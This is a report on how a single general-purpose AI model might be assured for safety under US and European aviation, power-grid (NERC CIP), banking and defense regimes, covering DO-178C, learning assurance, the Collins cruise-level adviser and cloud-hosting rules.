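# Safety assurance for one AI model sold to aviation, energy, finance and defense

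## What does it mean to assure one AI model for several regulated sectors?

Safety assurance is the work of showing that a system is acceptably safe for a particular job. The makers and operators of aircraft, power grids, bank models and weapons have done this for decades, under separate authorities that differ over what counts as adequate proof. AI companies now sell to all four sectors, and often sell them the same model. A general-purpose model is an AI model trained for many tasks, which buyers adapt to particular uses. The vendor is the company that trains, updates and sells the model. The deployer is the regulated organization that uses it, such as an aircraft maker, a utility, a bank or a military program. Each deployer works within an assurance regime, meaning the rules, standards and authorities that determine what proof of safety its sector accepts.

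In the United States, none of the four regimes certifies or approves a model by itself, though people sometimes describe models as "certified for aviation" or "approved for banking". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft and their equipment. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and its regional partners audit utilities. Bank supervisors examine banks, and the armed forces evaluate whole systems that may contain a model. A vendor that hopes to prove its model safe once and sell it in all four sectors has to work out exactly what that proof would establish.

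### One model in four jobs

Suppose a vendor sells one model to four customers. An aircraft maker builds it into a cockpit adviser that recommends when to change cruising level, based on fuel burn, wind and reports of turbulence. The pilot decides whether to ask air traffic control for the change. A utility uses the model to summarize grid alarms in a few lines for its control room operator, since a disturbance can set off hundreds of them within minutes. A bank uses it to draft credit assessments of business borrowers, which a loan officer reads and signs. A military command uses it for logistics, to plan which trucks and aircraft carry how much fuel to which unit, and by when.

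In all four jobs, a person reads the model's output before anyone acts on it. But the errors that matter differ, so each customer needs to know more than whether the model is accurate. If the adviser recommends a climb too early for the aircraft's weight, a pilot who follows it may have little margin above the stall. The alarm summary can be accurate in everything it includes and still omit the one alarm that pointed to an overloaded transmission line. A misread debt figure in a credit draft does modest harm once, but much more if the same error recurs across thousands of loans before anyone notices. An enemy may deliberately feed false data to the logistics planner, a problem the other three systems mostly don't have.

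### Who controls which layer

What the customer calls "the model" is really a stack of four layers, and different parties control them.

The weights, at the bottom, are the numbers (billions in a large model) that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The vendor controls them and may withhold much of the information about how they were produced. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the US bank regulators acknowledge that a bank buying a model may not receive the code, data or methodology that it would have for a model of its own.

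The next layer is the hosted service, which consists of the computers and software that run the weights, the vendor's standing instructions, its content filters and the switch that selects the model version for each request. The vendor usually controls this layer too, sometimes with a cloud provider, and can change the product's behavior here without changing the weights. When the deployer cannot rely on an outside connection, as in a cockpit or on a classified network, the deployer or its contractor takes control by running a copy on its own hardware. That copy may behave slightly differently from the original. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of military AI, requires evaluators to consider how a model is affected by being compressed or converted when it moves between platforms.

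The application sits above the service. For the alarm summarizer, it includes the data feed that brings alarms to the model, the prompt that tells the model what to do with them, and the screen that shows the summary, with or without the full alarm list beside it. The deployer builds the application or buys it from a supplier, who may not be the model's vendor. The last layer is the deployer's own procedures, which set out who may use the tool, what they must check before acting on its output, and when they must switch it off. The vendor has almost no influence over this layer, although much of the risk arises there. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators point out that even a fundamentally sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it.

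So the vendor can offer first-hand evidence about the weights and often about the service, but it cannot show from its own testing that a particular utility's operators will check the full alarm list when the summary seems odd.

### The vocabulary of proof

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* defines safety assurance broadly, as all the activities and documents that sufficiently justify a judgment that the risks are acceptable. The words "sufficiently" and "acceptable" leave room for each sector to set its own threshold. Certification is a narrower, formal act in which an authority declares that a product, person or organization meets stated requirements. Assurance can lead to a certificate, as it does in aviation, but it can also lead to an audit finding, a test report or just a bank's decision to start using a model.

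Verification and validation are the two checks that engineers most often confuse. Verification establishes whether a system meets its written requirements, and validation establishes whether it suits its intended use. Suppose the utility requires the summary to list every top-priority alarm within five seconds. Engineers would verify this by replaying recorded alarms and timing the output. To validate the tool, they would measure whether operators in a simulator find the fault sooner with the summary than without it. The tool could pass verification but fail validation, for instance by listing every alarm in an order that makes the cause hard to find.

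"Validation" does not keep this meaning from one sector to the next. The Federal Reserve and the other bank regulators use it to mean an evaluation of whether a model performs as expected, including its reliability and limitations, which covers some of what an engineer would call verification. In machine learning, the validation dataset is the data that developers use to tune a model while they are building it, and the Department of Defense follows that usage. A vendor's "validation accuracy" of 97 percent may therefore have been measured on the same data that guided its design choices, and a bank reviewer who took the figure for an independent check would be misled.

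An assurance case ties the pieces together. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated environment. Real cases run to hundreds of pages, but the form fits in three lines:

- Claim: During a disturbance on this utility's network, the display never hides an alarm that the operator must act on.
- Argument: Experienced operators have marked the alarms that needed action in past disturbances, and a separate rule-based check restores any such alarm that the summary omits.
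- Evidence: The operators' markings, the results of replaying those disturbances, and the test records of the rule-based check.

The middle line is the most important, and a folder of test results lacks it. A critic can also challenge it, by asking whether the next disturbance will resemble the past ones, or whether the rule-based check recognizes an alarm type that the utility added last month. The claim concerns this utility's network, so the bank could reuse almost none of the case as it stands. But engineers sometimes divide a case into modules. Here, the vendor would write a core case about the model, and each deployer would write a sector case about its own use.

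### What each authority judges

The central document in aviation is the type certificate, which the FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes as approval of the design of an aircraft and all its component parts. The applicant proposes how it will demonstrate compliance, then supplies the engineering data and conducts the tests. The agency decides which rules apply, checks the findings and oversees the flight tests. According to the FAA's roadmap, an aircraft with a standard airworthiness certificate must go through certification again to incorporate AI, so adding the cruise-level adviser to an existing airliner would require certifying that aircraft again. The agency holds the system designer and the AI developer responsible, never the AI, and expects the developer to be able to show that its product is acceptable. This comes closer to addressing the vendor than anything in the other regimes,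 though the approval still applies to the aircraft.

Grid regulation focuses on the organization. NERC, an independent nonprofit, writes reliability standards for the bulk power system, roughly the high-voltage network and the power plants that feed it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the standards, which then become mandatory, with substantial monetary penalties for violations, according to FERC's *ERO Enterprise Map by region*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 39.2 Jurisdiction and applicability*, users, owners and operators of the system must register and comply. The rule does not name software vendors. NERC says regional bodies check compliance through scheduled audits, spot checks and self-certifications. An auditor of the utility in the example would check whether it met the standards that apply to it, and would consider the quality of the alarm summarizer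 only where a standard touches on it.

The guidance for banks is looser. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. The new guidance leaves each bank responsible for its own practices, and its principles extend to models that the bank buys. It is not binding, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that non-compliance will not bring supervisory criticism. A footnote in the Federal Reserve text adds that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. According to the Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, examiners have also begun asking banks to map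 their AI uses in areas such as lending, and to explain how they use vendors and whether they have "kill switches".

The military both buys AI systems and evaluates them. Its testers assess whether a system is effective and suitable in operation, whether it survives attack and, where relevant, how lethal it is. Under the Department of Defense manual, they may test the AI model on its own, but they must test it as part of the system, together with the people who use it. Testing continues after the system is fielded. The manual binds the department's own offices, and its requirements apply to a vendor through the contract, which may, for example, give testers access to training data and trained parameters.

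From here on, this report uses the name "Department of Defense", as the test manual does, although the department now calls itself the Department of War. President Trump authorized the new name as a secondary title in September 2025 (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War*, 2025). Only Congress can make the change official, and the House passed a bill to do so in July 2026 (Freking, *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming*, 2026). A November draft of the annual spending bill kept the older name (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense*, 2026).

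| Regime | Who is answerable | What the authority judges | When | Does the rule bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (FAA) | The applicant for approval, usually the aircraft or equipment maker | The design of the aircraft and its component parts | Before approval, with monitoring in service | Yes |
| Power grid (NERC, under FERC) | Registered users, owners and operators of the bulk power system | The organization's compliance with reliability standards | During operation, through audits and spot checks | Yes, once FERC approves the standard |
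| Banking (Federal Reserve, OCC, FDIC) | The bank, for bought models as well as its own | The bank's management of model risk | Validation generally before first use, then monitoring; supervisors examine the bank periodically | No, though unsafe practices can bring action |
| Military (Department of Defense) | The program manager and the test organizations | The system with the model inside it, in realistic use | During development, before fielding and throughout service | Yes for the department; vendors through contracts |

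The last column can mislead because a binding rule may barely cover the model, as with a grid standard written before anyone put a language model in a control room. Non-binding guidance may directly address the important questions about the model. The banking guidance does this for conventional models, though both it and the military manual exclude generative AI.

### Why reuse the proof, and why refuse it

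The vendor has a clear interest in reusing assurance work, because all four deployers will ask how it trained the model, how the model handles malformed input and how the vendor protects the weights from tampering. Answering from scratch each time costs money and produces no new information. Updates multiply the cost. The FAA expects a developer to put each new version of a trained model through safety assurance, and accepts that this limits how often the model can be updated. If all four sectors expected the same, a vendor with monthly releases would face 48 rounds of assurance a year. Deployers might also gain from sharing results. A mid-sized utility is unlikely to have the staff to test a large model thoroughly, and a fault that a bank finds could also matter in a control room.

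Regulators have practical reasons to hesitate before accepting a model on evidence produced elsewhere. The Federal Reserve and other bank regulators warn that similar models can present different risks at different banks, and that practices that suit one bank may not suit another. If proof does not automatically carry over between two banks, a regulator can hardly assume that it carries over from a bank to an airliner. Most of these authorities also have legal power over the deployer but not the vendor, so an authority that accepted the vendor's file unread would have to hold the deployer accountable for a model the deployer might not understand. For this reason, the bank regulators say that sound practice includes understanding a purchased model's design, development data and performance.

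Outside evidence is still allowed. The Department of Defense tells its testers to make maximum use of all relevant data, including the contractor's own tests. The FAA encourages the aviation community to consider standards from outside aviation, and the bank regulators let outside parties validate a vendor's product. None of these provisions makes another sector's decision binding. A measurement of how often the model invents a figure that was not in its input would be relevant to all four customers in the example. A simulator trial with airline pilots might persuade the FAA, but the utility would learn almost nothing from it about how its own operators would handle four hundred alarms at three in the morning.

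## What does aviation require of software, and can a neural network meet it?

Aircraft and avionics makers justify most of their software under one standard, DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues as ED-12C. As Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, both the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it as a way to show that airborne software complies with their rules. DO-178C lists objectives for software development, on the theory that a disciplined, fully documented process leaves few dangerous errors behind. It sets no failure rate for the software itself, because numerical targets apply to the system that the software is part of.

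### From a hazard to a tested line of code

Before anyone writes software, engineers do a functional hazard assessment, in which they list each function of the aircraft and the consequences of its loss or malfunction. The worst consequence sets the design assurance level (DAL), a grade from A to E, which determines how many of the objectives apply.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code coverage that the tests must reach |
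|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Statements, decisions, and modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major | 62 | Statements |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None |

The level also depends on the aircraft. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), a failure that would require level A on a large passenger aircraft may require only level C on many small private ones. For small drones, the FAA considers level D potentially appropriate even for a system that could cause loss of control.

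Most of the standard's objectives concern verification. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) count 43 verification objectives, only nine of which apply at level D. The number drops steeply from level C to level D, which matters a great deal for neural networks.

The process depends on traceability, which means recorded links between requirements, code and tests. Suppose a conventional cruise-level adviser has the requirement "never recommend a level above the maximum for the aircraft's present weight". Developers break this high-level requirement into low-level ones that are precise enough to code from, such as "look up the maximum level for the current weight and reject any candidate above it". They then record which lines of code implement each low-level requirement and which tests exercise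 it. An auditor can use these records to find the requirement that justifies any line of code, or the test for any requirement.

Developers write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. Untested code may mean a test is missing or the program contains a function the requirements don't call for. At level A, developers measure modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome while the others stay fixed.

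Say the adviser displays "climb" if the higher level saves fuel, and either pilots have reported smooth air there or the crew has switched off the turbulence filter. Three yes-or-no conditions allow eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | Saves fuel | Smooth air | Filter off | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Climb |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No advice |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No advice |
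| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Climb |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the fuel saving, and the output changes, which shows that the fuel saving affects the output on its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for smooth air, and tests 3 and 4 for the filter. Test 1 alone would execute every statement, and tests 1 and 2 together would take the decision both ways, which is all the coverage that level B requires. But if the programmer had written the filter condition backwards, both tests would still pass. Test 3 would expose the error, because the display would recommend a climb into reported turbulence with the filter on. Ten conditions allow 1,024 combinations, but 11 well-chosen tests can often satisfy MC/DC.

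### Why the method breaks down for a neural network

The code that runs a neural network is short. In a common design, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The program repeats this thousands or billions of times. In almost any run, some totals will be positive and others negative, so one input takes the only decision in the code both ways. Because that decision has a single condition, the same input also satisfies MC/DC. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment where one random input covered 100 percent of a network's code. The figure is correct but almost worthless as evidence, because the weights determine the network's behavior. Reversing the sign of a thousand weights could ruin the output, and the coverage report would still show 100 percent.

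Traceability fails for a related reason. A developer can trace a comparison in hand-written code to a requirement, but can't do the same for a weight of 0.37, because training set all the weights together and each may contribute to many behaviors. According to the FAA, the learned algorithm replaces the lower-level requirements, and the designer can no longer derive them from the higher-level requirements or show that they cover those requirements. The agency expects its regulations to remain adequate, since they require only that equipment perform its intended function without unacceptable hazard, but it says the existing software guidance is not enough.

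Developers could treat the weights as configuration data, which DO-178C allows them to keep in a separate file, but they would then have to verify all the behavior that results from the file's contents. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practical for a small table of settings but impossible for a large network.

There is a route for neural networks at level D. Engineers train the network as part of the system design and hand it to the software team as a finished set of low-level requirements, which the team must translate faithfully into code. Level D does not require anyone to trace or verify low-level requirements, so the objectives that a network cannot meet do not apply. Developers still have to write sound high-level requirements and test the finished program against them. The argument is valid under the standard as written, but it works because level D requires little, and it adds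 nothing to our understanding of what the network has learned.

*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by the same researchers, applies the approach to a network that finds airport signs in camera images. It considers three hypothetical products that use the network. One reads signs aloud to a pilot who can see them anyway (level D), another brakes the aircraft if the pilot ignores a sign such as "do not enter" (level C), and a third guides an aircraft that has no pilot (level B or A). The same network needs a different assurance level in each product, so a finished model has no assurance level of its own, even within a single sector.

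For the level D version, they treated the training images as part of the requirements and had people review them. They used 500 images from a flight simulator, split among training, tuning and testing, and about 50 real frames from cockpit videos. The requirement was 95 percent precision, and the network exceeded 99 percent on the combined test images. This result is respectable but weak evidence, partly because the test set helped to shape the model. When the network failed simulated test images, the team studied the failures, corrected the data and trained it again. There were also too few real images. Even if the network made no errors on 50 independent images, its true error rate could still be almost 6 percent at 95 percent confidence, above the 5 percent the requirement allows.

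From level C upward, something has to replace the lost coverage and traceability. Dmitriev and colleagues list several candidates, including measures of how widely the tests activate the network's units, and monitors that raise an alert when activations leave their normal range. Mathematical analysis can also check a property over a whole region of inputs instead of a sample. Cofer (2023) describes such an analysis of a collision-avoidance network. It showed that the aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Code coverage would not have revealed this fault.

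### The planned standard, ED-324/ARP6983

In 2019 EUROCAE and SAE International, a US-based engineering standards body, formed a joint committee to fill the gap. Its main product, a standard numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE, will leave DO-178C in place and add a layer above it for the parts of a system that learn from data.

That layer deals with the "machine learning constituent". SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee to an FAA meeting, defines this as a bounded set of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Developers treat the set as a single unit for assurance. In a cruise-level adviser, the constituent would include the network, the code that converts weight and wind into inputs for it, and the code that turns its output into a flight level. The boundary matters because a wrong unit conversion can do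 as much damage as a badly trained network.

Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V, running down from aircraft requirements to code and back up through tests at each level. The new standard adds a second V, which makes a W. In the learning part, developers set requirements for the constituent, collect and check the data, train the model, and verify it before anyone writes flight software. They then implement the model on airborne hardware, under DO-178C and the equivalent hardware standard, and test it again in the system because it may behave slightly differently in the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that developers have to check for such differences in the integrated system, because they cannot rule them out by examining the software or hardware item alone.

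This work provides the evidence for "learning assurance", EASA's term for planned and systematic action to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. It must also show that the model meets its requirements and works on inputs that were not in its training data. In EASA's version, applicants must show that their data are complete, accurate and correctly labeled for the intended conditions. They must measure performance on independent data and quantify how much worse the model might perform on new inputs. They must also record how they produced each version, from the raw data to the delivered weights.

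In the 2025 draft of issue 1, SAE International and EUROCAE cover only models that do not adapt in service and that were trained by supervised learning, meaning from examples labeled with the correct answers. The draft goes no higher than level C and its equivalents for air traffic equipment, so an applicant cannot use the standard if the hazard assessment gives a more severe result. It also excludes information security and human factors, so an applicant would have to address an attack on the model, or a pilot's excessive reliance on it, by other means.

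Publication of Issue 1 has been delayed repeatedly. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. The target later moved to the third quarter, according to EUROCAE's annual report. In late October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the document as a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026. Applicants cannot yet cite a final text, and the scope might still change. The committee has given no date for levels A and B. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its members had not agreed on even initial guidance for those levels.

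### Europe writes the rules first, the FAA starts with projects

EASA wants a general framework before it approves many applications. It sorts AI into three levels by the role left to people. Level 1 assists a human, Level 2 cooperates with one, and Level 3 is advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. (These numbers are unrelated to the design assurance levels.) In November 2025 the agency published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, which cover Levels 1 and 2. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the European Union's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the framework to each body of aviation regulation.

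Neither step is complete. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, as of September, EASA had not yet responded to them or issued the second proposal. Meanwhile, the agency handles early projects through special conditions, based on guidance it calls concept papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would initially accept no machine learning at level A or B, and only supervised learning done before installation. The newest concept paper, released for comment in June 2026, explores Level 3 systems and further techniques, including reinforcement learning.

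The FAA instead plans to start with individual projects, beginning with functions of low criticality, and use the experience to write general guidance later. An applicant with a real product agrees with the agency on an issue paper, which records a novel certification question and how they will settle it for that project. The FAA is concentrating on what it calls learned AI, which stays fixed once installed, and has left AI that keeps learning during operation to research. In its 2024 roadmap, it planned position papers on particular uses for early 2026 but set no date for advisory circulars, the documents that normally tell all applicants what the agency will accept. The FAA acknowledges in the roadmap that this flexibility has a drawback, because uncertainty about acceptable methods keeps products off the market.

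The two agencies also differ over what should count as proof. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA objects to the draft standard's emphasis on the development process, as opposed to evaluation of the model that will actually fly. In meetings with industry, the agency has described six characteristics for which it expects applicants to write requirements and supply evidence:

- precision, or how closely the output agrees with the reference data
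- behavior, both inside the intended operating conditions and outside them
- expected error in use, as a statistical measure
- confidence in the calculated output, also in numbers
- sensitivity, or how far the output moves when an input changes slightly
- completeness of the data over the whole range of valid inputs

This dispute may matter more to the vendor of a general-purpose model than any publication date. A vendor that trained its model before an aircraft maker approached it can no longer collect the data under an aviation process, but it can still measure the finished model's error and sensitivity. The FAA's position therefore suits such a vendor better, though the last item on the list still involves the training data, and a vendor that will not disclose that data would have trouble satisfying either agency.

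### The Collins cruise-level adviser

The FAA's approach has led to an agreement with Collins Aerospace, a large avionics maker, on a function Collins built called Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins and the FAA chose this function because little could go wrong. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the function is rated level D.

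Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at Collins, told a conference panel that the goal of the exercise was to test the certification path itself, and that the work with the FAA took more than a year (Evans 2025, *Certifying the Future*). Collins gained no new capability from it. Ford also said that Collins freezes a model after training and verification, so the same input always gives the same output.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe what the company submitted. A white paper set out the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which it is supposed to work. Collins described how it had collected and selected the training data and how it had trained the network, including the tools and settings. It also supplied test results to show that the trained model met its requirements for accuracy and reliability, and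 the criteria for the advisory function.

The two sides then agreed on a method of compliance, which states how this evidence would satisfy the airworthiness rules. The FAA recorded it in an approved issue paper, project number SP06883WI-Q, which applies to several of its technical standard orders (minimum performance standards for types of equipment). The network was a small part of a larger program, but this did not reduce the assurance it required.

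This is progress, because a regulator and a manufacturer have agreed in writing on what evidence a neural network needs. But the approved document covers only the method of showing compliance and is not a certificate for an aircraft with the function installed. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the kinds of evidence but not how much error the FAA was prepared to accept, so another applicant could follow the same list and still not know the threshold.

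The task was also unusually easy to test. Cruise level depends on a fairly small set of numerical inputs with known ranges, and the older algorithm can in principle supply a reference answer for any combination of them. The FAA lists using a network as a quick substitute for a slow calculation separately from using one to recognize images or perceive surroundings. The agreement is therefore weak evidence for a network that processes images, and weaker still for one that processes free text.

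### Where a large language model stands

A large language model, the kind of general-purpose model behind most chatbots, fits poorly into issue 1 of the planned standard. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in a large body of text, mostly without labels from people, and then usually adjust it by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The committee has left reinforcement learning for a later issue, and EUROCAE expects the preparatory study in mid-2027. Issue 1 would therefore not cover the second stage, even if the first counted as supervised learning with the next word as the label.

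Europe is more open to generative AI, at least in its documents. Aviación al Día describes the scope of NPA 2025-07 as extending from machine learning to generative AI, and mefby's *EASA AI concept paper*, a personal essay, says that EASA's guidance now explicitly includes large language models. But 120magl's *Christmas Challenge*, a blog's summary of the rulemaking, lists generative AI among the future technologies for which EASA is preparing. In any case, NPA 2025-07 is still a proposal with unanswered comments, so it can't be the basis for an approval. The FAA's roadmap discusses language models only as tools for work on the ground, so an aircraft maker that wanted one in the cockpit would have to negotiate its own issue paper.

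If the cruise-level adviser from the four-customer example were submitted for approval, the main obstacles would be the high-level requirements and the tests. No team can review trillions of words as a statement of what the adviser should do, the way it could review 500 pictures of airport signs. The FAA also expects data to cover all valid inputs, and for free text nobody can say where the valid inputs end. Randomness would be a smaller problem, since the vendor could freeze the weights, as Collins did, and the aircraft maker could switch off random sampling. If the reasoning of Dmitriev and colleagues holds, the level D objectives don't exclude such a model outright. The aircraft maker could narrow the job by letting conventional software choose the cruising level and using the language model only to word the message. The hazard assessment would still have to consider a message that gives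 the wrong level in fluent English.

Software at level E has no objectives to meet because it has no effect on safety. A language model that answers passengers' questions about connecting flights could qualify for this level if the aircraft maker showed that it could not disturb anything else on board. Cockpit uses are at the demonstration stage. Ryan describes a system that helps crews organize information and compare options. It was one of ten finalists in a competition that EASA held in September 2026, but being a finalist does not count as approval.

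Work on the ground divides in the same way. Equipment that supports air traffic control can endanger aircraft, and the planned standard covers it alongside airborne systems. Other uses are less critical. *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) describes an FAA project with three vendors to ease the burden on controllers. One participant said the project did not focus on "safety critical functions".

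Language models face fewer barriers in office work. Stoppa (2025), in *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems*, proposes using them to manage the regulations that apply to new types of engine. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, shows the agency's work on AI-based tools as separate from its main rulemaking task. The FAA sees promise in language models for developing and testing software and tracing requirements, but warns that they can produce false material. It holds companies responsible for their compliance documents however they create them.

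A language model that never runs on an aircraft can still affect the aircraft's safety. If engineers use the model to draft tests for level A software and then check every test themselves, the assurance comes from their review. But if they skip a required check because the model has done it, DO-178C requires them to qualify the model as a tool, which means showing that its output is reliable enough to replace that check. The model's developer would then again be asked for requirements and evidence.

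## What do the NERC standards require when AI helps run the power grid?

A utility picks its own control-room software, and NERC's standards govern what the utility does with it. Two groups of standards matter for the alarm summarizer in the four-customer example. The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover cybersecurity, and the operating standards cover the people and tools that run the system from hour to hour. They may require the utility to protect the summarizer from tampering, record who has access to it and keep trained operators in charge. Neither group requires the utility to find out how often the summaries are wrong.

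### How a standard becomes binding

Section 215 of the Federal Power Act lets FERC certify one organization to develop mandatory standards, subject to FERC's approval, as FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), or Order No. 919, explains. FERC chose NERC in 2006. Teams from the industry draft each standard, and the industry then votes on it. The vote is a real obstacle. NERC's draft *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026) puts the 2026 failure rate at 82 percent for first ballots and 59 percent for third ballots. Once a standard passes, NERC's board adopts it and files it with FERC. FERC can approve it, send it back or order NERC to address a specific problem, but it cannot write the standard itself.

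In another rule issued on the same day as Order No. 919, FERC (2026) estimated that a revised cybersecurity standard would affect 1,673 US entities. They include owners and operators of power plants and transmission lines, the balancing authorities that match supply to demand, and the reliability coordinators that oversee whole regions, but not software vendors.

Six regional entities do most of the checking, and they audit transmission operators at least every three years. An auditor examining the summarizer would ask for documents such as the utility's inventory of systems, its list of people with access and its assessment of the vendor. NERC publishes a plan each year for where auditors should concentrate. The 2027 plan has five areas of risk instead of seven but keeps most of the CIP requirements from 2026, according to *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan*, a summary by the consultancy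 Ampyx Cyber.

A utility that breaks a standard must correct the problem and may have to pay a penalty, which NERC must file with FERC. The legal maximum is more than $1 million per violation per day. Penalties must be reasonably related to the seriousness of the violation and reflect the utility's efforts to fix it. FERC can also enforce a standard on its own.

### The 15-minute test

Most CIP duties apply only to systems that could quickly harm the grid. A programmable electronic device meets the definition if its loss, degradation or misuse would adversely affect equipment that the bulk electric system needs to run reliably, within 15 minutes of the device being needed or malfunctioning. The utility applies this test itself, and an auditor may disagree with the result.

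If the summarizer receives a one-way copy of the alarms and the full alarm list stays on the operator's main screen, the operator can still read the list when the summarizer fails. The utility then has a fair argument that the tool is out of scope, because its failure would change nothing on the grid within 15 minutes. The same model would probably be in scope if the utility configured the screen to show only the summary when more than a hundred alarms arrive at once. An omitted overload alarm could then leave a line carrying too much current until it trips.

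A summary is harder to classify when it is officially optional but operators rely on it because the full list is on another screen and they have stopped looking at it. The definition covers degradation and misuse as well as outright loss, and utilities must disregard redundancy in the affected systems, so a spare alarm display may not be enough to keep the tool out of scope. Many of the same requirements also apply if the utility connects the summarizer inside the protected network of a high- or medium-impact system, even if the summarizer does not meet the 15-minute test.

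Each system in scope is rated high, medium or low impact. The control centers of reliability coordinators and of larger transmission operators are high impact. Smaller control centers and the most important plants and substations are generally medium. Everything else in scope is low and has far lighter duties. The rating depends on the facility the system serves, so a model has no impact rating of its own, just as it has no design assurance level of its own in aviation.

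### Access, information and suppliers

The table lists the CIP standards most relevant to a summarizer at a high-impact control center. FERC approved the newer versions in March 2026, and they become mandatory on July 1, 2028.

| Subject | In force now | Approved successor | What the utility must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and rating | CIP-002-5.1a | CIP-002-7 and CIP-002-8 | Identify the system and rate its impact |
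| Staff and access | CIP-004-7 | CIP-004-8 | Train and vet people with access, and remove access promptly |
| Network perimeter | CIP-005-7 | CIP-005-8 | Control connections, including the vendor's remote access |
| System security | CIP-007-6 | CIP-007-7.1 | Limit open ports, apply patches, log events |
| Configuration | CIP-010-4 | CIP-010-5 | Record the configuration and control changes to it |
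| Information | CIP-011-3 | CIP-011-4.1 | Identify and protect sensitive system information |
| Supply chain | CIP-013-2 | CIP-013-3 | Plan for risks from vendors |

The information rules can apply to a tool that the 15-minute test excludes. They protect information that someone could use to break into a grid control system or threaten its security. A single low-voltage alarm from a substation would seldom qualify. But an engineer who wants better summaries might add a network diagram and a table of device addresses to the model's prompt, and together these probably would qualify. The utility would then have to authorize everyone who could obtain and use that information, and protect it in transit to the model and wherever the model's host stored it.

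CIP-013 is the NERC standard that deals most directly with vendors. It requires a utility to have a written plan for judging the risks of a purchase. Among other things, the plan must cover how the vendor will report security incidents, disclose known vulnerabilities, tell the utility when vendor staff should lose access, and help verify that software is authentic and unaltered. A vendor could do all of this with digitally signed files, a security contact and good procedures. The requirements don't cover the model's training data or how it behaves when a substation sends alarms in an unfamiliar format. The standard also excludes contract terms and the vendor's performance under them from the scope of compliance, so an auditor can fault a utility for lacking a plan or ignoring it, but not because the vendor broke the contract.

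The supply-chain rules are changing again. Johnson (2026), in *2025-06 Project Update*, describes revisions that would produce CIP-013-4 and CIP-010-6. CIP-010-6 deals with configuration, where AI creates its own problem because a vendor's update can change a model's behavior without changing the configuration the utility has on record (Ampyx Cyber, *AI Change Management for Utilities*).

### When the vendor hosts the model

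The current CIP rules are based on the assumption that a utility can identify the hardware it uses. A cloud customer buys a service whose hardware may be anywhere. Folkerth (2026), in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services*, says that standards written for devices cannot be applied to cloud services. Folkerth works for a regional entity and belongs to the team drafting NERC's cloud rules.

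If a hosted summarizer passed the 15-minute test at a high-impact control center, the utility would have to identify the devices that ran it. It would also have to show that everyone with access to those devices, including engineers at the vendor and the cloud provider, had been through background checks and training. A vendor that serves thousands of customers from shared machines could hardly produce such records for one utility. Alrich concludes in *Waist deep in the Big Muddy* that larger utilities cannot run monitoring or control systems in the cloud without risking violations of many CIP requirements.

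*The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* argues that a utility can put low-impact systems in the cloud without adverse consequences, because it can produce all the necessary documents itself. Folkerth reports, however, that some firms already run cloud-based control centers for power plants and are crossing the 1,500-megawatt threshold for medium impact as they grow.

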